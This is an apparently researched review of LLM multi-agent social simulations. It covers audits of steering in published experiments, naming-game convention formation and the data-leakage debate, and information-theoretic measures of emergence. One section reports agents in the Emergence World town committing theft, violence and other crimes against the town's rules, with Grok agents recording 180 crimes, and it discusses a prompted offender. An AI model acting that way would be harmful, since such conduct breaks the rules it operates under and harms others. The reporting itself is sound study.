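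The biggest gap for judging emergence is in the interaction principle, which requires agents to affect one another but doesn't require evidence that their interaction produced the result. The naming of Linden Square could meet all six principles even if the agents would have chosen the same name without communicating.

### Five experiments, repeated

The auditors also repeated five published experiments, first as designed and then with the faults repaired. They picked studies that had released their code, claimed a resemblance to human behaviour and broken the rule on steering or on unawareness. The comparisons show what particular repairs change, but five studies chosen this way cannot be used to estimate how often published results fail.

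In their simulation of fake news, Liu and colleagues (2024) told their agents that people often show confirmation bias and instructed them to do the same. When the auditors repeated the study, 30 agents on gpt-3.5-turbo talked for 20 rounds, and two of them started with a false story. At the end, 56.1% of agents believed the story with the instruction and 32.8% without it, a difference of 23.3 points (95% interval 11.5 to 35.1). When the auditors reworded the prompts, the difference was 16.1 points. The instruction clearly mattered, but it did not account for all of the belief. The result rests on only six stories, with three runs each, and it varied by story. When the story was a scientific falsehood, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, nearly all the runs without the instruction ended within five rounds with no agent believing it.

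According to Fritz Heider's balance theory, three people settle into stable, or "balanced", patterns, such as three mutual friends or two friends with a common enemy. A later extension also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) told agents who liked whom and asked them to update their own relations. In the audit, agents had to work out the others' relations from conversation, and the share of balanced triads fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Agents in the original design often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is the audit's best direct evidence that recognising an experiment affects behaviour.

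The repair also changed the measurement, because a program now had to classify each agent's free-text description of the others as positive or negative. Its mistakes could make balanced triads look unbalanced. But when the auditors made only the interaction changes, which by their description included the new measurement, the share of balanced triads hardly moved, which counts against this explanation. Balance also did not vanish. The runs started from all 64 possible combinations of likes and dislikes, and only five of these (8%) are balanced if both members of a pair must feel the same way.

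In a version of the telephone game, Liu and colleagues (2025) told a chain of 15 agents to pass messages along as accurately as possible. Without that instruction, the meaning drifted faster. The auditors found no significant difference between this neutral version and one that asked for inaccuracy, but a p-value of 0.079 is weak evidence that the two are alike. They list message decay among the effects that vanish or reverse under their principles, which is odd, because the decay grew stronger and the relatively high accuracy of the original chains disappeared.

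Cho and colleagues (2025) studied herding by showing a single agent a sentence that said how many others had chosen each answer. The auditors replaced the sentence with a conversation in which other agents argued for a particular answer, and ran 2,152 questions. The odds that the agent would switch were 1.54 times as high in the original design. If 30% switched after a conversation, for example, about 40% would switch after reading the count. Part of the gap may exist because a stated count of ten to nothing is a clearer signal than an impression formed in four turns of talk. The auditors also had to tell the other agents which answer to favour, so they steered the repaired version too.

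De Marzo and colleagues (2023) added agents to a network one at a time and let each choose friends from a list of names and friend counts. A few agents became very popular, as in many real networks. In a revised design, each newcomer instead chatted with every existing member and chose friends based on its impressions, without seeing the counts. A few agents again became very popular. Both networks were compatible with a power law, in which the number of agents falls off slowly as the friend count rises, and their exponents, 1.90 and 2.13, were statistically indistinguishable. The result therefore survived the revision, but the evidence is modest because with 300 agents it is hard to reject a power law even if it is wrong. Larger networks would have required too many conversations. The revised design needs about 45,000 for 300 agents and would need more than three million for the original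 2,500.

### When steering belongs to the question

Removing an instruction changes what an experiment tests as well as its result. The fake-news experiment tests how a story spreads among agents that favour what they already believe, but if the sentence about confirmation bias is removed, it tests how readily gpt-3.5-turbo believes false stories. Both are reasonable things to study, though the first may be closer to what a sociologist wants to know, since people do show confirmation bias. Likewise, people who play the telephone game usually try to be accurate.

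Agent-based modellers have always written behaviour into their agents. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, each agent prefers to have some neighbours of its own kind, and the neighbourhoods end up far more divided than that preference requires. Researchers accept the built-in preference because the degree of segregation does not simply restate it. The same standard could apply to prompts. An instruction to favour familiar beliefs is a problem if the finding is that agents favour familiar beliefs, but not if the finding is about, say, which network shape lets a rumour survive.

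*The PIMMUR Principles* accepts much of this. It allows researchers to make agents selfish to study how selfish people play a game, and its principles are not meant for studies of machine groups that make no claim about humans. But a paper could be included in the audit without making such a claim, so some studies may have failed for lacking human data they didn't need. All of the roughly ten open-ended agent societies that gave enough information to be judged on realism failed, and some of them may have been meant only to study how AI agents behave.

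A simple model can be useful. Schelling's agents have no biographies and barely any memory, and his model is useful because anyone can see why it behaves as it does. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language-model agents can be useful in the same way, since nobody can read the rule a language model follows. Still, a simple experiment can measure one thing well. The herding study had only one agent and so didn't simulate a crowd, but it measured how an agent responds to a stated majority, and a modeller could build that response into a simulation of a crowd.

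### One run or many

Repeats are missing from much of this literature. Larooij and Törnberg found that most of the 35 papers relied on a single run, and they partly blame the cost. They imagine 100 agents with ten interactions each in every one of 100 steps, which makes 100,000 calls to the model. At the prices of June 2025, one run would cost $5 on a small model and $100 on a better one. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They put the second figure at half a million dollars, but their own prices give $100,000.)

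Those costs are a better explanation for the lack of large sweeps than for the lack of repeats, since ten runs of one condition would cost $50 on the small model. Real prompts are often much longer than the 100 tokens assumed here, which raises the cost, but researchers can usually afford a few repeats. Repeats can matter a great deal. In the original version of the fake-news experiment, the final share of believers had a standard deviation of 32 points across stories and runs, so one run could easily have ended at 25% or 85%.

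A single run can get a lot of attention, as happened with Emergence World, a simulated town in which Akkil and colleagues compared models over 15 days. Each world had ten agents and the same rules against theft, violence and arson, but no enforcement. All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived with no recorded crimes, and 98% of their votes were in favour of proposals. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived, but their crime count rose steadily. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, never voted and all died. In the mixed world, three of the ten agents survived. Angelo (2026) reported in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that Claude was the safest and that Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct within four days.

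Akkil and colleagues say that they ran each configuration several times and published figures from one representative run per world. They report that the numbers varied between runs but the broad outcome for each world stayed the same, which makes it more likely that the contrast between a stable Claude world and a collapsing Grok world is real. But their main results don't include the number of runs or the spread, so a reader cannot tell whether 180 crimes is typical. They also say that they did not design the study to rank models for deployment.

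In a follow-up study, *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (November 2026) rebuilt the town from the released prompts and logs, because the original program is not public. They used only Grok agents, in 79 runs across four preregistered studies, and report that their baseline reproduced the original results. The researchers conclude that such studies need several runs per condition, because runs with identical rules varied so much.

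Evidence builds up slowly, even when researchers compare matched runs. In one study, researchers tested whether crime falls when agents can prove a report with a signed record of every action instead of relying on witnesses. They ran the two conditions in five matched pairs, and in four of them there were fewer crimes with the signed record. If the record made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 19% of the time.

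The same study bears on whether the violence emerged. In the rebuilt town, one agent committed between 86% and 100% of all the crimes, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues list as a limitation that a prompt had instigated this agent. Much of what looks like the breakdown of a society in the crime totals therefore came from a single agent that was prompted to offend. It is not clear that the same was true of the original Grok world.

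## Do agents form conventions, or recall them from training?

So much happens in a simulated town that it is hard to tell what caused any particular event. Researchers who study conventions often use the much simpler *naming game*, in which each agent tries to choose the same name for an object as the agent it meets. The game has a mathematical theory and has been studied in experiments with people and, since 2025, in several with language-model agents. It is also the subject of the best-documented dispute about whether such agents reach agreement by interacting or already know from training how the game ends.

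### The rules of the game

Luc Steels described an early version of the naming game in 1995, and Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2006. The agents are simple scripts, and each keeps a list of words that starts out empty.

1. The program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
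3. If the listener has the word too, both agents delete every other word from their lists.
4. If the listener does not have it, the listener adds it.

The lists grow for a while and come to overlap, then one word takes over quite suddenly. No word has an advantage, so the winner differs from run to run. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* that the number of interactions needed to reach consensus grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, so four times as many agents need about eight times as many interactions.

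People behave similarly. In 2015 Damon Centola and Baronchelli had volunteers play in pairs without seeing what the rest of the group was doing, and whole groups still settled on one name. In 2018, with Joshua Becker and Devon Brackbill, they added a committed minority who always used a different name. The rest of the group switched to that name once the minority made up about a quarter of the group.

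*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) adapted the human version for 24 agents running on the same model. The program picks two agents at random and sends each a prompt with ten letters to choose from, in a new random order each time. The prompt also lists both players' choices and the resulting points from the agent's last five interactions. The two agents choose at the same time, and each gains 100 points if their choices match or loses 50 if they don't. The prompt describes a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", with the instruction to make the choice that earns Player 1 the most points. It doesn't mention a population, although the agent's partner usually changes between interactions.

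### Agreement without a favourite

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game 20 to 40 times each on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models. Populations on all four models settled on a single letter, and they did so by round 15 on every model except Llama 2, the oldest. In further tests, populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

The researchers also asked agents with empty memories for their first choice, thousands of times. When the whole alphabet was available, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A, and their populations then settled on A, as in the Linden Square example. When the pool had ten letters and no A, Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no detectable preference, but their populations still agreed on a letter, which individual preferences cannot explain.

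Even so, some letters won more often than others. This is easiest to see with a pool of only two letters, Q and M.

| Model | Agents choosing M first, with an empty memory | Runs that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias*, which agents do not show individually. The evidence is strong for the Llama models but weak for Claude, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

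The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by checking how agents respond to short histories. After one match, an agent nearly always kept its letter (99.4%). After one mismatch, it nearly always switched to its partner's (97.3%). The preference for M appeared in the third interaction. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, the agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Overall, agents chose M about 56% of the time by their third interaction. From then on they met M more often, matched on it more often and so kept it.

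"No individual bias" therefore means no bias with an empty memory. A researcher can find the asymmetry in a single agent by showing it an invented history. Interaction determines which histories the agents get, and the model determines how they respond to them. Instruction tuning does not seem to cause the asymmetry, because a version of Llama 3.1 without it leaned 63% towards one of two random strings by the second interaction.

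Once a population had settled, the researchers added agents that always played the other letter. With Claude, five of 24 agents (21%) could overturn either convention, which is close to the human figure. With Llama 2, it took 16 of 24 to displace M and 11 to displace Q. With Llama 3, six agents in 48 displaced M, and one displaced Q. With Llama 3.1, it took ten of 24 to displace M, but populations abandoned Q without any of these agents.

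### The charge of data leakage

*Data leakage* means that a model's training text contained the experiment or result that researchers are now testing it on. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that it could explain these conventions. The agents might recognise a coordination game and copy how people play it, which they know from the literature. To an observer, this would look the same as agents working out a convention for themselves.

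To see whether models recognise the game, the researchers gave 14 of them the rules, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game will converge "globally". Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, but fewer, predicted overall convergence. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades by hand.

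Barrie and Törnberg go further in their abstract, claiming that the models "simply reproduce conventions they already encountered during pre-training". Their test cannot show that because, like the recognition test in *The PIMMUR Principles*, it doesn't measure whether a model uses its knowledge of the game while playing. A memory of coordination games also seems unlikely to explain why 24 agents would choose M. In some runs, Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings, for which no published winner can exist, and populations still agreed and favoured one string of each pair.

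Barrie and Törnberg also object to a line in the program that cuts an agent's word list down to the last matched word, which would make later matches more likely for purely mechanical reasons. But this rule does not seem to have dictated the agents' choices. The prompt includes the full pool of words every time, and in the published figures, a Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner playing M switched to M 94% of the time.

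The complaint applies much better to the experiment by De Nobili and colleagues, where the program does delete the other words and the language model only answers yes or no when the listener hears a word. If the model always said yes to words on the list and no to all others, the result would be the classical game, so agreement alone is weak evidence about the model. The models' departures from this rule are more interesting. At the lowest temperature (the setting for randomness in a model's output), populations running on Phi-3, a small model, still used about seven words after 90,000 interactions. However, the question in the prompt was "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the word. "No" is a sensible answer if the word is already there, so the wording may explain some of these departures.

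### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) gave several models the same rules and asked whether the opponent was one player or a whole population. Every answer described a single opponent. The strategy that GPT-4.1 recommended in Barrie and Törnberg's test, to "lock in" the first successful choice, works with a single opponent but fails in a population of 24, because pairs that first matched on different letters would each stick with their own and the population would never agree.

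The agents' actual habits in their first interactions wouldn't produce agreement either. Suppose every agent plays whatever its last partner played. When an agent playing M meets one playing Q, they swap letters, and when two agents play the same letter, both keep it. Either way, the number of agents playing each letter stays the same. Agreement must therefore depend on how agents weigh several past interactions together, which goes beyond the advice that models gave about the game.

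The reply also cites the committed-minority results. If agents were reproducing an outcome memorised from training, a small committed minority should not be able to change it, and Llama 3.1 populations should not abandon an established letter unprompted. This is good evidence against a memorised outcome but weaker evidence against a memorised strategy, because an agent that has learned from its training text to follow its partners would also follow a committed minority.

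The two sides disagree partly about what the experiment was for. Flint Ashery and colleagues count a convention as emergent if it spreads through local interactions without a central authority, and by that definition it doesn't matter where agents learned to play. They also state in the original paper that their agents are not stand-ins for people. Barrie and Törnberg ask what would show that models organise themselves "in ways similar to human populations", which is a more demanding standard. They would like a game that no model could have read about, but they point out that researchers would have to invent one that is also informative about human behaviour. The two sides agree on some cases. When Flint Ashery and colleagues informally tried the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, most models' responses cited the literature as the basis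 for their choices.

### Taking away the reward

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects that when agents in a game earn points for matching each other, the outcome follows largely from the payoffs the experimenter put in the prompt. Such games show that agents can sustain a convention when they have something at stake, but not which conventions they would form otherwise.

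Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, removed the payoffs. Agents on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 took turns naming an object with made-up labels. No label was correct, agents received no reward, and the listener only recorded what it heard. The populations still converged, on different labels in different runs, so agents do not need a payoff to agree.

To explain this, Tanaka built a null model in which no agent prefers any label. Each agent holds a probability for each label. A speaker draws a label according to its probabilities, and the listener shifts its own probabilities towards that label by a fraction α. This makes the listener slightly more likely to say the same label later, and these chance shifts add up until only one label is left. Tanaka calls this "memetic drift", after genetic drift, in which a gene can spread by chance alone.

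Now give speakers a slight bias h towards one of two labels. The favoured label then wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

With α = 0.2 and h = 0.01, values chosen only for illustration, an undecided speaker says the favoured label 50.25% of the time. That label wins about 60% of runs among eight agents and more than 99% among 100 agents. GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" showed the same pattern. Groups of eight varied from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat".

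This makes it hard to establish that agents start out neutral. Ten thousand private answers measure a preference to within about one percentage point either way, so they would usually miss a lean of a quarter of a point. In this example, a lean that small is enough to decide the outcome among 100 agents. Some of the collective bias in the 2025 experiments could therefore be undetected individual bias amplified by interaction. This cannot fully explain the Llama 3 results, though, because its agents leaned slightly towards Q at first and its populations chose M every time.

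### Bias and the size of the group

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), the group behind the 2025 experiments, avoided the sampling problem. With two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories, so they took the probability of each word after each history directly from the model. They could then simulate populations of any size by looking up these probabilities, without running the model again. They did this for four models and eleven word pairs, which they chose because models often treat the two words unequally.

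Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. Llama 3.1 agents, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay" when asked alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents from all four models had almost the same preference between "her" and "his", but populations from two of the models chose "her" and populations from the other two chose "his".

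The preference also grew with group size. GPT-4o agents had no private preference between "White" and "African", but their populations increasingly chose "African".

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

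Reversal is the best evidence so far that a group's choice can depend on more than its members' first answers, because polling the agents privately predicts the wrong winner. A classical naming game whose agents have a fixed bias does not reproduce reversal, since interaction in that game only strengthens existing preferences. If the agents were only reproducing the textbook result, they should also have agreed every time, but large Llama populations often failed to settle between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more".

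These results also show that a large population can settle on the same name run after run even when its members start out neutral, so a repeated winner does not prove a strong prior. To identify one, researchers also need the agents' private answers, and ideally runs at several group sizes. In a related argument, Anagnou and Salge say that a *norm* needs a regular pattern, agents that sustain it by rewarding or punishing one another, and the possibility that another group in similar conditions would settle on something else. The naming game with 24 agents meets this definition, though only weakly on the last condition, which a population large enough to reach the same word every time fails.

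The result still depends on the model's training, which produced all 1,365 probabilities. Flint and colleagues think the initial biases may reflect patterns in the training text, though later training and the prompt probably contribute too. But nobody could predict the winning convention from those probabilities without working through the interactions, which is close to what Bedau means by weak emergence.

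### Shuffling the list

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, shows how easily a detail of the prompt can be mistaken for a social process. The paper introduces SILICA, a set of five games for testing agent populations. Its naming game again has 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. A convention counts as formed once at least 95% of the last 50 interactions are matches. Ten of twelve models produced conventions, six of them at interaction 50, the earliest point at which the rule can detect one.

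Transcripts survive for five of these six. In all five, the first twenty interactions were all matches on the first name in the list, even when the agents had no earlier interactions. Every agent had received the names in the same order, and the program recorded the first name whenever it could not read an agent's reply.

Bin Tareaf then listed the names in a different random order for each agent and made the program fall back on a random name. Seven of the eight models in this version still converged in every run, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. (The paper elsewhere describes R1-Distill as no slower than before, which contradicts these figures.) The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long. The five models that had agreed instantly now needed 75 to 129 interactions, but still settled on the same name. So list position explains why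 agreement was instant, and a shared bias toward the name itself explains at least part of the remaining agreement.

Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents do negotiate once the cue from the list is gone. They probably adjust to one another somewhat, but the delay is weak evidence for it. After 75 interactions each agent has had about six turns. Nearly all of the last 50 interactions had to be matches, so most of the disagreement ended within the first 25, or about two turns each. Agents with no preference could hardly settle on one of ten names that fast. The private figure is again missing, here the names that agents with an empty memory choose from a shuffled list. If each agent picked the same name 97.5% of the time, about 95% of pairs would match (0.975² ≈ 0.95), and a population with no memory at all could be mistaken for one that had formed a convention.

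The classical game needed a median of 2,076 interactions in the same study, so even with shuffled lists the language-model agents were between two and 28 times as fast. The classical agents have no favourite word and also follow a different rule, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The baseline is not standard either. In the 2025 experiments, the curve for the classical game ran close to the curves for the agents, most of which agreed by round 15. If a round there means 24 interactions, as it does in the group's later paper, that is about 360 interactions. The studies measure agreement differently, which may account for some of the gap, but any claim that agents are faster than the classical game depends on how the researcher sets that game up.

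SILICA also includes a version that rewards agents for *not* matching, which partly meets Barrie and Törnberg's request for an unfamiliar game. Bin Tareaf reports that convention formation "is not reversed" in this version and counts this as a sign of robustness. But if this means that agents kept agreeing even when it lost them points, it suggests that their agreement had little to do with the incentives.

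The tipping points for committed minorities did not closely match the human results. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models, and none fell within the human range of 21 to 25%. Two models tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more. In two other models, no minority up to 40% succeeded. With 24 agents, however, 20% and 25% differ by about one agent, so the two models that tipped at 20% were close to the human range.

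### What the controls leave standing

No single control settles the dispute, because each one tests a different explanation.

| Control | Explanation it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask agents with an empty memory | The group result is the sum of first choices | Biases too small to detect, or that appear only after some interactions |
| Shuffle the list for each agent | Agents all pick the first item | A shared preference for the name itself |
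| Use random strings as names | The model remembers which name wins | A remembered way of playing |
| Remove the payoffs | Agents agree only because matching pays | A tendency to repeat whatever is in the prompt |
| Add a committed minority | Agents head for a fixed ending | A remembered habit of following partners |
| Vary the size of the group | The group only strengthens individual preferences | Where the agents' responses to their histories come from |
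| Ask whether the model recognises the game | The model does not know the game | Whether it uses that knowledge while playing |

Agents do not seem to need identical weights to agree, since *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that populations mixing different models adopt the strongest model's convention. Chance remains a good explanation for which name wins in small groups without a clear favourite. A shared prior explains most of the agreement for some models and lists of names, including several in SILICA, but it cannot explain the cases of reversal.

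None of the controls rules out the possibility that agents learned *how* to play from their training text. Some of that text may have been about coordination games, and much of it presumably showed people going along with one another. Barrie and Törnberg think that researchers cannot exclude this without strict control over the training data, and they are probably right. This matters little to a company that wants to know what its agents will do, because the agents bring the same habits to their work. It matters a lot to a sociologist, who might otherwise treat a strategy copied from human writing as independent evidence of how people form conventions. Human experiments also have this problem to some extent. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

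## Can reshuffled records show that a group is more than its members?

Most of the controls in the naming games required running the agents again with something changed. A statistical approach needs only the record of what each agent did in each round. The researcher measures how well the group's behaviour predicts its own next step and subtracts what single agents' behaviour predicts. The researcher then repeats the calculation on reshuffled copies of the record, called *surrogate data*, which serve as the null model. If the real record scores clearly higher than the copies, something that the reshuffling destroyed must have contributed to the score.

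Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this approach to groups of agents playing a guessing game and concluded that the right prompt can turn a group of separate agents into a collective. Judging that conclusion requires some information theory.

### Redundancy and synergy

*Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A witness who always reports the toss correctly gives 1 bit of information about it, one who guesses gives 0, and one who is right 75% of the time gives about 0.19.

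If two witnesses both saw the coin, their information is *redundant*, and if only one did, it is *unique* to that witness. Information can also be *synergistic*, meaning that it takes both sources to get it. A staircase light with a switch at each end is on when the switches are in different positions, a relation called XOR. If the positions are random, you need to know both to predict the light better than chance.

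In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed dividing the total into these parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Researchers can estimate the total information and the information from each source alone. This gives three equations for four unknowns, so they must add a rule to define one of the parts, and different rules give different results. Suppose a door opens only when two people both press their buttons, and each presses half the time. Together the buttons provide 0.81 bits about the door, and each alone provides 0.31. One common rule counts the smaller of the two single amounts as redundant, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) uses a different rule and reports 0.31 bits of synergy for the same case. *The mathematical landscape of partial information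 decomposition* (2026) reviews these rules and compares their formal properties, but not their performance on real data.

### The whole minus the parts

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, found a way around the choice of rule. They call a feature of a group emergent if it helps to predict the future in a way that no single member does. Their practical criterion is

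S = I(V(t); V(t+ℓ)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+ℓ))

where V is the group signal, Xₖ is the state of agent k, and ℓ is a delay, such as one round. The first term is how well the group signal predicts itself, and the sum is how well the agents predict it one at a time. Rosas and colleagues proved that a score above zero is enough for emergence in their sense. Three cases with two agents show what the score responds to.

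- **A persistent XOR.** Each agent sets its switch at random every round, except that the light always stays as it began. The light predicts itself perfectly (1 bit) and neither switch predicts it at all, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.
- **Identical agents.** Both agents hold the same bit, which never changes and is also the group signal. The signal predicts itself perfectly, but so does each agent, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With ten identical agents it would be −9.
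- **Strangers.** Each agent holds a bit that changes very rarely and without regard to the other agent. The group signal is the sum of the two bits, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼ and so contains 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Each agent's bit provides 0.5 bits about it, so S comes close to 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The identical agents show that the measure penalises redundancy, because it subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. A negative score therefore cannot rule out emergence, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge. The strangers are a bigger problem for detecting interaction. They have never had contact, but they score half a bit because it takes both of them to work out a sum. A positive score therefore has to be compared with a null model before it can count as evidence that agents affected one another.

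Rosas and colleagues also tried the criterion on the Game of Life, Bedau's example of weak emergence. They let two small patterns collide on a 15-by-15 grid and used the types of pattern present as the group signal, which scored 0.58 bits. Their definition concerns what predicts what, whereas Bedau's concerns whether one has to run the simulation to learn the outcome, so a pattern could satisfy either one without the other.

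### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl adapted a game that Robert Goldstone and colleagues had used with people. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was "too high" or "too low". The agents cannot communicate, see each other's guesses or find out the size of the group.

If the agents all reason alike, they get stuck. In an example from the web page Riedl published with the paper, ten agents have to guess numbers that add up to 55. If everyone guesses 5, the total is 50, and if everyone guesses 6, it is 60, so identical agents would go back and forth between the two for ever. To reach 55, some agents have to guess higher than others.

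The main experiment used GPT-4.1 and three prompts, with 200 groups for each.

- *Plain* explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- *Persona* adds a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who is fond of classical music.
- *Theory of Mind*, a psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think, keeps the character and asks the agent to consider what the others might guess.

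The last prompt goes further than its name suggests, because it mentions that others may be guessing higher or lower and tells the agent to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". If those agents then complement one another, this shows that they can follow the instruction without communicating, but they did not come up with the idea. No group received the instruction without the characters, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of combining the two.

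### Two ways to reshuffle a game

For the analysis, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into two bins, low and high. The group signal was the group's error, also sorted into two bins, and the delay was one round. The record can be laid out as a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent.

One reshuffle breaks identities. Within each round, the program deals the ten guesses out again at random among the agents. The total stays the same, but an agent that always guessed low no longer does. If the real record beats these copies, it mattered which agent made which guess. (When all ten agents guess the same number, this reshuffle changes nothing, as with the 24 agents who had all chosen Linden.)

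The other reshuffle breaks alignment in time, and the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, each agent's sequence stays intact while the sequences shift against one another. In the appendix, the program moves blocks of rounds for all agents together, which keeps simultaneous guesses together but breaks up the longer sequence. These are different null models. Shifting the two strangers' sequences against each other would leave their score as high as before, so the test would correctly find nothing. Moving blocks of rounds would break up their slow changes and lower the score of the reshuffled copies, so the test could wrongly find that the strangers were coordinating.

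Riedl's main analyses used 200 reshuffled copies of each group's record. A group's p-value is the share of copies that score at least as high as the real record. For each group, Riedl also subtracted the median score of the copies from the real score, and tested whether these corrected scores tended to be above zero.

### What the records showed

On the practical criterion, the pooled result for GPT-4.1 was very strong, both for all 600 groups together and for each prompt. The corrected scores were also above zero under each prompt, most clearly under Plain. Riedl repeated the experiment on four other models, with 100 groups per prompt. The table gives p-values, first for the pooled test and then for the corrected scores under each prompt.

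| Model | All groups pooled | Plain | Persona | Theory of Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.011 | 0.233 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.662 | 0.215 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.052 | 0.010 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Of the four additional models, only Llama 70B passes every test in its row, as GPT-4.1 does. The two kinds of test give conflicting results for Gemini and for the smaller Llama model under the Plain prompt. Qwen3's agents kept getting stuck in loops of reasoning, so Riedl added a line to their prompt telling them to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once. This may have made them steadier than the other models' agents.

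Riedl's second measure, emergence capacity, needs no group signal. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, it estimates how much of the pair's joint next move can be predicted only from both agents together. For GPT-4.1, 32% of groups were individually significant on this measure (37% under Plain, 44% under Persona and 18% under Theory of Mind). The pooled test was highly significant for all five models.

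The web page describes both measures as "significantly elevated" under the Theory of Mind prompt, but in the paper's main tests of GPT-4.1, the evidence for both is weakest under that prompt. The information that three agents together provide about the group's next error did rise sharply (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, against 0.97 under Plain and 0.85 under Persona). However, three agents provided no more information than the best two of them, and Riedl attributes the stability to agents aligning with the same overall signal. This is good evidence that the groups became more predictable, but this kind of alignment is redundancy, much like that of the identical agents that scored −1.

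Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had characters, and even more so in the Theory of Mind condition. One agent explained its choice by citing its experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling numbers". The particular characters in a group made no detectable difference.

Even so, GPT-4.1 groups solved the game about equally often under all three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl measured both over the first ten rounds only, because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop synergy. He also tested whether the Theory of Mind prompt improved success by raising synergy, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

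### When 3.5% of groups are significant

On the practical criterion, about 3.5% of the individual GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05. That is slightly less than the roughly 5% expected by chance if the agents had no effect on one another and the null model were right. The pooled p-value was nevertheless below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both figures can be right. Riedl pooled the results by Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all the groups. With 600 groups and no effect, the expected total is 1,200, and a pooled p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires a total of about 1,650. If the 600 p-values were spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.5, no single group would be significant, but the total would be about 1,720. Weak evidence in the same direction adds up across many groups, just as a coin's 55% bias towards heads is hard to detect in 20 tosses but obvious in 10,000.

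The pooled p-value depends heavily on the groups that are not individually significant. With Llama 8B, almost the same share of groups (3.3%) was individually significant, but the pooled p-value was 1, which happens when most groups score lower than their reshuffled copies. The penalty for redundancy is a likely reason, since most of these groups were stuck swinging between too high and too low.

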